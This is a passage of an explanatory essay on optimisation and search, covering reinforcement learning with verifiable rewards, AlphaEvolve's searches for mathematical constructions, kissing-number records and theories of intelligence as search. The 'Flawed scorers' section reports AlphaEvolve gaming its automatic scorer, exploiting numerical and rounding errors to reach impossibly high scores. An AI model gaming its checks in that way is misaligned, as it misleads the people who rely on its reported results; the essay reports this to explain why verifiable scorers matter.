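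Real networks can also fit arbitrary labels, as Du and colleagues observe. If someone assigned ten labels to photographs at random, a large network could reach 100 per cent accuracy on the training set but only about 10 per cent on new photographs. Kawaguchi and Huang found that networks covered by their guarantee generalised on a natural dataset but not on a random one. Good performance on new data thus depends on regularities in the data as well as on successful optimisation.

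A third goal is to find the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, for a task. A network that predicted the moves of average chess players as well as possible would have the lowest loss on new games of theirs, but it would also reproduce their blunders. Reinforcement learning tries to avoid this problem by rewarding results instead of imitation.

### Solutions that the system never samples

Developers now train language models on mathematics and programming problems by rewarding solutions that pass an automatic check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce. Suppose the model makes eight attempts each time a problem comes up. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, at least one of the eight succeeds about 0.8 per cent of the time. If the chance is one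 in a billion, the problem has to come up about 125 million times, on average, to produce the first success.

Go programs that learn by self-play have less of this difficulty because one side wins almost every game, even when both play at random, whereas a hard proof has no comparable partial success to learn from.

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to estimate the range of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems on 2 per cent of its attempts before reinforcement learning. After training, it might solve 60 of them on 90 per cent of attempts and never solve the other 40. Pass@1 would then have risen from 2 to 54 per cent, but pass@256 would have fallen from about 99 to 60 per cent.

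Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Trained models solved more problems than their base models at small k but fewer at large k in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered pass@256. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

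Training also fell well short of what the base model could already do. With each of six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A policy that always solved every problem the base model can solve in 256 attempts would be far better than any policy that training produced.

Some of the earliest objections concerned the measure, pass@k. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), pass@k gives credit for lucky answers, and trained models improve at every k if the reasoning must also be correct. Luck probably does not explain everything that Yue and colleagues saw. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 very hard problems that the base model solved, and the same trend appeared in programming, where guesses rarely pass the tests. *Revisiting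 Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model overtook the trained one at 7 billion weights but not at 32 billion.

Several 2026 experiments found that reinforcement learning does extend a model's reach under suitable conditions:

- In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), ordinary training changed pass@256 by −0.5 percentage points on average. Training with a curriculum matched to the limits of the model's ability raised it by 9.8 points.
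- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed to solve in testing, and some became solvable. Learning only from problems on which all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256, while learning from easier ones could lower it.
- *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes the training of a model with a trillion weights. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, but pass@1 kept climbing.

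These results show that such training can do more than repeat what the base model could find in a few hundred attempts, but how much more is less certain. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that long training brought continued gains on some difficult tasks and plateaus on others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method that protects rare correct answers during training and found that the method mainly prevented losses. The paper recommends distillation, curricula, search or tools for adding new kinds of solution.

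Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the trained model can solve a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. But a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so under a literal reading of this definition, the base model can already solve everything. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts an ability as new if exhaustive sampling from the base model fails to show it, and attributes such gains to combining existing skills reliably. For example, if each of a solution's ten steps succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the whole solution succeeds about 0.6 per cent of the time. Raising each step to 95 per cent raises the whole to about 60 per cent. The paper also found that some existing abilities get worse as average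 performance improves.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the base model ever produces complete solutions and whether it has the separate skills those solutions require. In tests on three small models, some versions could perform every step reliably but did not improve, because they never sampled a full solution. A modest amount of training on worked examples that combined the steps was enough to make reinforcement learning effective. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a similar result for a chain of parities. Imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning failed, but a method that showed the model part of the solution, then gradually less of it, succeeded.

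### Does the path decide which solution training finds?

Some writers on AI risk suggest that gradient descent may reach distant, optimal regions of the search space whatever path it takes. Their main evidence is grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, answers new ones correctly. Studies of the weights found that the general solution had been developing alongside the memorised one long before it affected the network's answers. On this view, the gradient points partly towards the best solution from the start, however far away it is.

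The parity experiments by Barak and colleagues support part of this. The loss hardly changed for most of the training, but the relevant weights grew steadily throughout that time. In a million runs, no network found the answer near the start by luck, as some would have in a random search. However, the training time needed depended heavily on the random starting weights, and it was longer for larger problems than the trend from small problems would suggest. Parity also has a single right answer, so every successful run had to end with the same function.

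When many solutions fit the examples, the starting point can determine which one gradient descent finds. The network that ended at (1, 1) or (3, −1) had no poor local minima, yet its output for a new input depended on its starting weights. The convergence theorems also don't support the claim about distant regions, because their proofs show that a very wide network has a global minimum close to its starting weights.

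Training history affects language models too. Qu cites work by Kang and colleagues in which models that scored higher after imitation training sometimes ended up weaker than lower-scoring ones after identical reinforcement learning. The 9.8-point gain from a curriculum is further evidence, since it came from changing how problems were presented to the model. Much longer training might remove some of these differences, but nobody has shown that it would.

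The stuck ReLU node and the 30-bit parity both show that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best region from every starting point. A weaker claim, that most ordinary starting points lead to networks with similar scores, fits much of the experience with large networks. Networks with similar scores can still behave differently on inputs that are in neither the training data nor the tests.

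## Language models that search for mathematical constructions

An optimiser can combine a trained language model, which proposes candidates, with an ordinary program, which scores them and keeps the best. Researchers have used this combination to look for mathematical constructions, such as arrangements of spheres or sets of whole numbers, that maximise or minimise some measure. For many of these problems, nobody knows the best possible score.

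### The loop behind FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Suppose the task is to draw as many links as possible between 50 points without creating a triangle or a loop of four links. Local search would start from a random network and add or remove one link at a time as long as the score improved. The 1,225 possible links give 2^1225 possible networks, so the search can easily end in a poor local optimum.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, searches through short computer programs that produce such objects, instead of through the objects themselves. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, came out in 2025 and works in the same way with longer programs:

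1. The system starts with a few simple programs.
2. It selects some of the better-scoring programs and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes modified versions of them.
4. An automatic scorer, usually supplied by the user, runs each new program and grades the result.
5. The better programs join the pool, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The search consists of selection, scoring and repetition. The model applies learned judgement in step 3, using its training to make changes that fit the program's syntax and logic. Random edits to the text would nearly always break the program. The model's bad ideas do little harm because they score low and drop out.

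The best network on 50 points, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 links and can be described in a short program. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) suggest that good constructions often have such short descriptions, while countless messy local optima have no simple program. Searching among programs would then favour good constructions. This approach relies on an assumption about the problems, as every successful search must under the no free lunch theorem, and the assumption fails where the best construction has no pattern.

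For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues used what they call search mode, in which each evolved program is a search heuristic. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. The language model writes these heuristics, so one slow call to it can start a fast conventional search through millions of candidates.

Better judgement can replace some of the search. FunSearch used millions of samples from small models and did not benefit from larger ones, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models. The two systems differ in other ways, so the models may not account for the whole reduction in samples. In a more direct test on one fairly easy problem, AlphaEvolve needed about twice as many calls with a cheap model as with one that cost 15 to 30 times as much. The cheap model was still the least expensive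 way to beat the published record, at a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other 8. Google DeepMind (2025) had earlier reported that, on just over 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in 20 per cent.

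These counts compare AlphaEvolve with earlier researchers, so they bear mainly on the relative claim. The eight failures refute that claim for AlphaEvolve, since people had already found something better. The 59 successes can't establish the practical claim, because on an open problem both the old record and the new one may be far from the optimum.

Some of the matches also came more from the training data than from search. When a problem was well known, the language model often proposed the known solution almost immediately, and the researchers had to disguise the problem to make the system try anything else. But some of the new records cannot have come from the training data, because nobody had published results as good.

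AlphaEvolve sometimes reaches a global optimum. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists among its results the optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaEvolve's output did not show that the arrangement was optimal, and the proof that fewer tiles would not suffice is separate.

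Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could probably have obtained any one of the 67 results in a few months. AlphaEvolve took a day or two for each, and its users were not experts in many of the fields. Terence Tao, another member of the team, warned that AI's achievements in mathematics so far are "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", though the team's own study is unusual in reporting its failures.

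### Flawed scorers and stalled runs

AlphaEvolve optimises the score the program computes, which may differ from the quantity the user cares about. In the first problem the team tried, which concerned how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, the scorer estimated the overlap numerically. AlphaEvolve eventually got impossibly high scores by proposing highly irregular functions that exploited errors in the estimate. In a geometry problem that required certain distances to be equal, the scorer allowed a tiny rounding error. AlphaEvolve then put many of the points in almost the same place, so that the distances differed by less than the allowed error.

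A stronger optimiser makes this problem worse because it is more likely to find the scorer's errors. The remedy is a scorer that rejects any construction it can't verify. For example, a scorer that checks whether a function is positive at 100 points will miss dips below zero between them. It can avoid this error by calculating a guaranteed lower limit for the function on each interval and accepting the function only if every limit is positive.

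Other runs stalled until a person helped. One run looked for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, the set {0, 1, 4, 6} has four members and covers 1 to 6. Mathematicians score such a set by dividing the square of its size by n, and lower is better. This set scores 16/6, or about 2.67. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers 1 to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat it unaided, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers supplied code for a classical construction called a Singer difference set.

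In another case, AlphaEvolve improved its result after a hint that contained no method. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a q × q grid, with a special arithmetic in which lines wrap round the edges. Every point of the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to leave out as many points as possible. When q is the square of a prime, mathematicians know how to leave out about q√q points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q. For q near 10,000, these figures are about a million and 92,000. Georgiev and colleagues then ran the experiment again, telling the system only that the better result was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q√q points, and later matched the known figure.

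Nobody can truthfully give that hint on an open problem, because nobody knows whether a better result exists. A run that has stopped improving looks the same whether it has reached the optimum or is stuck far below it. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

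### Kissing spheres in 11 dimensions

The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in a plane and 12 for spheres in three dimensions. Mathematicians know the exact value only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In 8 dimensions, for example, 240 spheres can touch the central sphere, and mathematicians have proved that 241 cannot, so an arrangement of 240 is a global optimum.

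In 11 dimensions, the record number of non-overlapping spheres of radius 1 touching a central sphere of the same size stood at 582 for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 in 2025. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres in advance and placed each centre 2 units from the centre of the central sphere, so that every sphere touched it. Two spheres overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart, so each pair at a smaller distance d added a penalty of 2 − d, and the system minimised the total. Unlike a count of correctly placed spheres, this total shows how close an arrangement is to having no overlaps.

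The penalty cannot be negative, so an arrangement with zero penalty is a global minimum of that objective. Such an arrangement proves that 593 spheres fit but gives no evidence about whether 594 would, which is a question for a new search with a new objective.

Ganzhinov had found his own arrangement by considering only highly symmetrical ones. In Aalto University's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, he called the bound of 593 still quite weak and predicted that someone could push it "well beyond 600". Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* that AI agents later raised the bound past 600. The agents worked on EinsteinArena, a public website where they submit solutions, discuss them and build on one another's best results.

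For a while several agents made small improvements to the same arrangement, whose penalty stayed near 0.156. Then one submitted a different arrangement of 594 spheres with a penalty of 0.0119. Further work reduced the penalty to about 10^-10. Another agent replaced the objective with a sum of squares that was easier to minimise, which reduced the penalty to about 10^-50. The agent then found that nearly all the inner products, which measure the angles between spheres, were close to simple whole numbers. Rounding them gave an exactly valid arrangement.

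Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the result. The same steps produced arrangements of up to 600 spheres. The arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres all share 496 spheres, and a search restricted to a more general kind of exact coordinates reached 604.

Georgiev and colleagues list 868 as the best proven upper bound. The arrangements of 582, 592 and 593 each held the record, and none was a global optimum. The arrangement of 604 could be one, but proving it would require lowering the upper bound by 264.

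### How much of the gap the records have closed

Bianchi and colleagues list 15 problems on EinsteinArena. For most of them, the previous best result came from AlphaEvolve. By May 2026, agents had improved on 11 of the previous results. For some of these problems, Georgiev and colleagues give a proven limit that no construction can pass. The table compares four of these problems. The last column shows the total improvement over the record from before AlphaEvolve, as a fraction of the distance from that record to the limit.

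| Problem | Aim | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Best by mid-2026 | Proven limit | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | High | 592 | 593 | 604 | 868 | 4% |
| First autocorrelation problem | Low | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | 1.50286 | 1.28 | 3% |
| Erdős minimum overlap problem | Low | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868 | 0.379005 | 3% |
| Second autocorrelation problem | High | 0.88922 | 0.961 | 0.9626 | 1 | 66% |

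Three of the four gaps have hardly changed, and people contributed part of the gain on the fourth. AlphaEvolve's quick first attempt reached 0.8962, and two mathematicians then raised this to 0.901564 with gradient-based methods. A longer run of AlphaEvolve later found that such methods worked well and improved the result much further. Its final function has 50,000 steps and no visible pattern.

As with the World Tour, the constructions may be closer to optimal than the proven bounds show. If the kissing number in 11 dimensions is 604, then the existing construction is already optimal, and the remaining gap exists only because the proven upper bound is too high.

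Failed attempts to beat a record are also weak evidence that it is optimal. After AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032 on the first autocorrelation problem, the mathematician Damek Davis tried a range of other optimisation methods and could not improve on that value, but two later AI systems did.

### Changing the representation

The final step to 604 spheres in 11 dimensions came from treating the arrangement as an exact structure instead of a list of decimals. In *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest that finding a representation that allows progress may be a central part of solving hard problems with very large search spaces. Their AI system, Qiushi Engine, set new kissing-number records in 19 of the dimensions between 25 and 55, but did not improve on 604 in 11 dimensions.

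In 25 dimensions, the previous best arrangement, with 197,579 spheres, appeared to be full. Qiushi Engine made room for one more by moving a whole layer of 552 spheres without changing the distances between them. In 38 dimensions, earlier constructions had used only the shortest vectors of a lattice, which is a regular grid of points. Qiushi Engine also used some of the next-shortest vectors and gained 288 spheres.

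Whether an arrangement is a local optimum depends on which changes count as small. A searcher that moves one sphere at a time would be stuck at 197,579, but one that can shift an entire layer in a single move could improve on it. The travelling salesman heuristics escaped local optima in a similar way, by exchanging more links at once, but people had chosen those larger moves in advance.

Most of the gains were small, ranging from 16 extra spheres in 52 million to about 1 per cent. Yang and colleagues supply exact certificates that anyone can use to check that their arrangements are valid, but these do not show whether larger ones exist. *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (November 2026) announced better values for a range that includes seven of the 19 dimensions. For that paper, an AI agent wrote and ran the search code, and the human author chose the problem,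 the approach and the experiments.

It is hard to tell how much of this progress comes from more capable models. Later systems could also start from earlier systems' published arrangements and ideas, and some had more computing time.

### Open problems and late-2026 models

A cleaner comparison gives different models the same problems and the same budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 unsolved Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The benchmark gives no credit for an incomplete proof, whereas AlphaEvolve's scorer can rank two imperfect constructions.

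Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up, which raised the total to 5. These attempts cost more than $220,000 in computing, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. Astra solved two of the problems every time it tried, and the other three in only some attempts. On the remaining problems, 172 attempts produced no solutions.

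The low scores partly reflect the demand for a formal proof. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, the written argument took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

The number of solved problems has since risen quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks solutions from any source, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The total of 17 is not comparable with Astra's 2 out of 68, because Epoch AI's fixed budget did not apply to the outside solutions.

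Two of Astra's five solutions concern optimisation directly, and both changed the gap in ways that a search for better examples could not. Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Decades of better constructions had reduced the largest possible fraction from a half to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture, so no fixed fraction works, however small.

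Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, concerns how many links a network can have before it must contain a given tree (a connected pattern without loops). For example, three separate triangles form a network with nine points and nine links. This network can't contain a given tree with three links, because the tree needs four connected points. The conjecture implies that any network with nine points and ten links contains the tree, so nine links is the maximum without it. The constructions were already known and easy to describe. Astra's proof supplies the missing upper bound for every tree and every size of network.

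More capable models can therefore close an optimality gap by proving a theorem about all candidates at once. So far they have done this for a few problems, not including the kissing number in 11 dimensions, and the resources required are unpredictable.

AI systems have also helped to prove limits on how close fast algorithms can get to the optimum. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve to find small combinatorial structures that strengthen proofs about how hard certain problems are to solve even approximately. One is the travelling salesman problem with distances that obey the triangle inequality. Unless P = NP, the resulting limit applies to every fast algorithm, including any that AlphaEvolve could write.

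## Whether intelligence is the same as heuristic search

AlphaEvolve's loop of proposing, scoring and selecting is a heuristic search, but it works much better when its language model is good at choosing which changes to try. The word "intelligent" could describe the whole loop or only this skill at choosing changes, which keeps the search short. Researchers disagree in a similar way about how to define intelligence, and some add that much capable behaviour is a learned response that involves hardly any search.

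### Problem solving as search

The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed the heuristic search hypothesis in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). In their account, a problem consists of a test that recognises solutions and a generator that produces candidates. An intelligent system generates candidates and modifies them until one passes the test. It has time to examine only a tiny fraction of the possible candidates, so its intelligence lies in choosing well which to try next.

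The main argument for the hypothesis is that it explains how a limited system can solve problems. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks how anyone can look for something they do not already know. Newell and Simon answer that recognising a solution is different from knowing how to produce one. Any chess player can recognise checkmate, though none has a method that always leads to it. Newell and Simon also had evidence from two decades of programs that solved puzzles, played games and proved theorems by searching.

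Newell and Simon did not equate intelligence with the amount of search. A generator of candidate solutions could solve 5x + 2 = 3x + 10 by trying random numbers until one fits. A better generator subtracts 3x from both sides, then subtracts 2, then divides by 2, and arrives at x = 4 without considering an alternative. Newell and Simon still count this as search. Almost any step-by-step calculation would then qualify, which makes their heuristic search hypothesis hard to refute.

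Newell and Simon's account of chess also separates skill from the amount of search. Grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred branches, whereas programs of the time sometimes examined a million. The difference comes from stored knowledge, which Newell and Simon estimated at about 50,000 patterns for a master. They thought brute-force search was an unpromising route to good chess, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining about 200 million positions per second. A large enough search can therefore make up for a lack of selectivity, at least in chess.

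The lecture also anticipated the point of the no free lunch theorem. If solutions are scattered at random among the candidates, no searcher can show more intelligence than another, although one may find a solution sooner by luck.

### Stopping at a good enough option

In the 1950s Simon proposed a rule for deciding when to stop searching, which he called satisficing. The searcher sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that meets it. The searcher raises the level if good options turn out to be common and lowers it if they turn out to be scarce.

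Suppose offers for a house arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be any amount from £200,000 to £300,000. A seller who accepts the first offer of at least £290,000 will wait for ten offers on average and receive about £295,000. Raising the minimum to £299,000 brings in another £4,500 on average but requires about a hundred offers. Neither rule requires the seller to know the highest price that any buyer would pay.

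Economists have objected that satisficing is just optimisation with the cost of searching included. In the example, one more offer improves on a standing offer of t by

(300,000 − t)² / 200,000

pounds on average. At t = 290,000 this is £500, so if each further offer costs £500 in time and fees, a level of £290,000 is exactly optimal. But to calculate that level, the seller has to know the range of offers, how likely each amount is and what waiting costs. Simon's point was that people usually lack this knowledge and have to choose anyway.

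If intelligent systems usually decide by satisficing, they can succeed by their own standard without finding global optima. Newell and Simon acknowledge the weakness of that standard, that anyone can guarantee success by setting the aspiration level low enough.

### Intelligence as the source of better methods

*Efficiency Theory* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that are more efficient than brute force. Brute force is slow because it considers every possible answer, but it is the easiest method to invent and its answers are exact. On this definition, writing a program that finds the shortest tour by scoring every tour shows almost no intelligence, although the program always reaches the global optimum. Lin and Kernighan showed a good deal of intelligence in designing their heuristic, even though it does not guarantee the global optimum.

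Yampolskiy adds that a proof that P and NP differ would show that intelligence has an upper limit, because it would rule out an efficient algorithm for NP-complete problems. Such a proof would limit methods that must handle every instance, but Yampolskiy allows that an intelligent system may find efficient steps for particular instances without a general method.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His measure accounts for how much the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from that experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge, and one reaches a certain chess rating after 44 million games and the other after a thousand, the second is more intelligent by this measure, although they play equally well. Chollet regards skill as a product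 of intelligence, but the intelligence behind a program built for one task may be the programmer's. Concorde, which proves tours optimal but never learns a new task, would score close to zero.

### The mutilated chessboard

A well-known puzzle shows how much work a better method can save. An 8 × 8 chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the board exactly?

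A searcher could try domino placements until they have all failed. This is quick on a 4 × 4 board with two opposite corners missing. There are six ways to cover the first two rows, including those where dominoes stick out into the third. Two of them make the third row impossible to complete, and the other four leave two separate single squares in the bottom row. The 8 × 8 board has far more arrangements. With no corners missing, it has 12,988,816 complete coverings.

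Counting colours shows that dominoes cannot cover the damaged board. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each. The same short proof works for a board of any even size.

The argument applies to all possible coverings without examining any of them. Newell and Simon said that a system that discovered it would deserve high marks for intelligence. But they suspected that discovering it was still a kind of search, through possible representations of the problem instead of possible coverings. Simon and Craig Kaplan later tested people on the puzzle and found that they solved it faster when the squares were labelled "bread" and "butter" instead of coloured. The labels drew attention to the pairing, as one would expect if people search for a representation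 using whatever cues are available.

### How computers handle the same puzzle

A SAT solver can also attempt the puzzle. This program takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "a domino covers these two squares", and decides whether any assignment satisfies them all. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that a standard solver's proof for a 20 × 20 board runs to more than 65 million clauses, or logical statements. The basic rule behind such solvers is called resolution, and theorists have shown that the length of any resolution proof for the usual encoding must grow exponentially with the size of the board.

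Bryant and colleagues constructed much shorter proofs by having the computer write out the details of a counting argument that people supplied. Each square of the colour that lost its corners has a weight of 1, and every other square has a weight of 2. Every domino covers a total weight of 3, so the weight of any region that dominoes can cover is a multiple of 3. The damaged 8 × 8 board weighs 30 + 64 = 94, which is not a multiple of 3, so dominoes can't cover it. A proof therefore only needs to track the remainder after division by 3 from one part of the board to the next. This keeps the proofs below a million clauses for boards up to 140 × 140, or up to 384 × 384 if a repeated argument is proved once and reused.

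Language models can now supply such ideas too, at least when they are already in the literature. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write separate solvers for 189 families of SAT problems, for an average of $37 each. Many of the solvers recovered structure that the encoding had hidden. For example, one detected that a family of formulas described rooks on a chessboard, and proved that the formulas had no solution by counting rooks and rows. More than a quarter of the solvers recovered limits on how many variables in a group can be true, the kind of structure that counting arguments use.

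The specialised solvers were on average about five times as fast as the best general solver for each family, including the time to check proofs. Green and colleagues found that the solvers contained no new algorithms, so the speedup is evidence that the model can recognise which known idea fits a problem. It does not show that the model would have thought of colouring the board. The solvers could also be brittle. One scored about 10,000 times worse than the baseline because its test set included a formula with renamed variables and reordered conditions, which had not appeared in training.

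### When no such structure is available

The counting argument works only when the board has unequal numbers of squares of each colour. Suppose someone removes the two squares next to one corner, which share a colour, and any two squares of the other colour except that corner. This leaves 30 squares of each colour, so counting can't rule out a tiling, yet no domino can cover the isolated corner.

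More generally, dominoes can cover a region with equal numbers of both colours if and only if every group of squares of one colour has at least as many neighbouring squares of the other. The isolated corner breaks this condition because it is a group of one with no neighbours. A fast algorithm called bipartite matching finds either a covering or a group that breaks the condition, whatever the shape of the region.

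The same question with L-shaped pieces of three squares is NP-complete for arbitrary regions. Particular regions may still have short arguments, but unless P = NP, no fast method settles every case. This small change to the pieces removes the structure that made the domino problem easy, and an intelligent searcher can't restore it for arbitrary regions.

### Averaging over all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that does not specify how an agent works. It scores an agent π by how well it does in every computable environment μ:

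Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

A high score does not require optimal behaviour in any particular environment. Suppose there are only three environments, with lengths of 1, 2 and 3 bits and hence weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earns 0.9 in each is not optimal in any of them, but it scores about 0.79. An agent that behaves perfectly in the first two and earns nothing in the third scores only 0.75.

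Even an agent with the highest possible score would do badly in some environments. Suppose an agent has one chance to choose between two doors. In one environment the reward is behind the left door, and in another, equally simple one, it is behind the right. If nothing reveals which environment the agent is in, no agent can be perfect in both. An agent that always goes left, for example, is perfect in the first and fails completely in the second.

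Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest score by construction. It considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it, because no general procedure can tell which of those programs will ever produce an output. Hutter also defined a computable version, limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps, but each decision takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. If l is only 100, that is about 10^30 · t steps.

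The measure also depends on the programming language used to define K, and a peculiar language could make almost any environment the simplest. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unfavourable choice of language can make AIXI itself behave very badly. The ranking of agents therefore depends partly on which environments one expects to be common.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality replaces the impossible ideal with one that some program is certain to meet. For a machine M and a class of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

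l* = argmax V(l, M, E),

where l ranges over all programs that M can run, and V is how well the program does on that machine, including the effects of its slowness. Suppose a mail-sorting machine has ten seconds per letter. One rule takes a second and is right 70 per cent of the time, another takes eight seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time, and a third takes twelve seconds and is right 99 per cent of the time. The eight-second rule is the best of these, although the slowest gives better answers.

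Choosing among three rules is easy, but the definition covers every program the machine can run. There are 2^1000 possible strings of just 125 bytes (1,000 bits), and a small change to a program can alter its behaviour completely. Finding the best program is therefore again a global search problem. Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct the best sequence of rules from a given set for the mail-sorting problem, but nobody has such a method for general-purpose programs.

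The problem returns in a milder form. A designer can search for a good program once, with a larger computer and more time than the program will have for any decision. Russell and Subramanian also relax the standard and require only that a program, given a machine faster by some fixed factor, match the best program on the original machine. But if a machine has to find its own best program, the time it spends searching counts against its performance, and deciding how long to search is another problem of the same kind. At some point the machine has to accept a program without proof that it is the best, as Simon thought decision makers do anyway.

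### Searching now or learning beforehand

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways of finding a good answer. A direct optimiser compares candidate solutions after it receives a problem, as a chess program does when it explores possible sequences of moves. An amortised optimiser learns a mapping from problems to solutions beforehand, then answers each new problem with a single pass through the learned function. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but each answer afterwards takes little.

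With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the solution that scores best on its objective. An amortised one would produce the best prediction of a solution given its training data, and that prediction may be far from the best solution. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves a problem nobody has solved yet. A perfect model of today's texts would write what a present-day author might imagine such a book to contain.

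Millidge expects advanced AI to rely mostly on learned answers (amortised optimisation), with some direct optimisation added, because learned answers take much less computation. People seem to work this way too. They handle familiar tasks with little deliberation, especially when tired or busy, but can plan ahead when a problem is new and they have the energy. This is a strong argument against equating intelligence with search, unless one is willing to call most skilled human behaviour unintelligent. However, someone or something usually had to search for the solutions that an amortised system learned from.

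### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), earlier titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how far learning can replace search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimates. To play, the transformer rates each legal move and chooses the highest-rated one, without exploring any replies.

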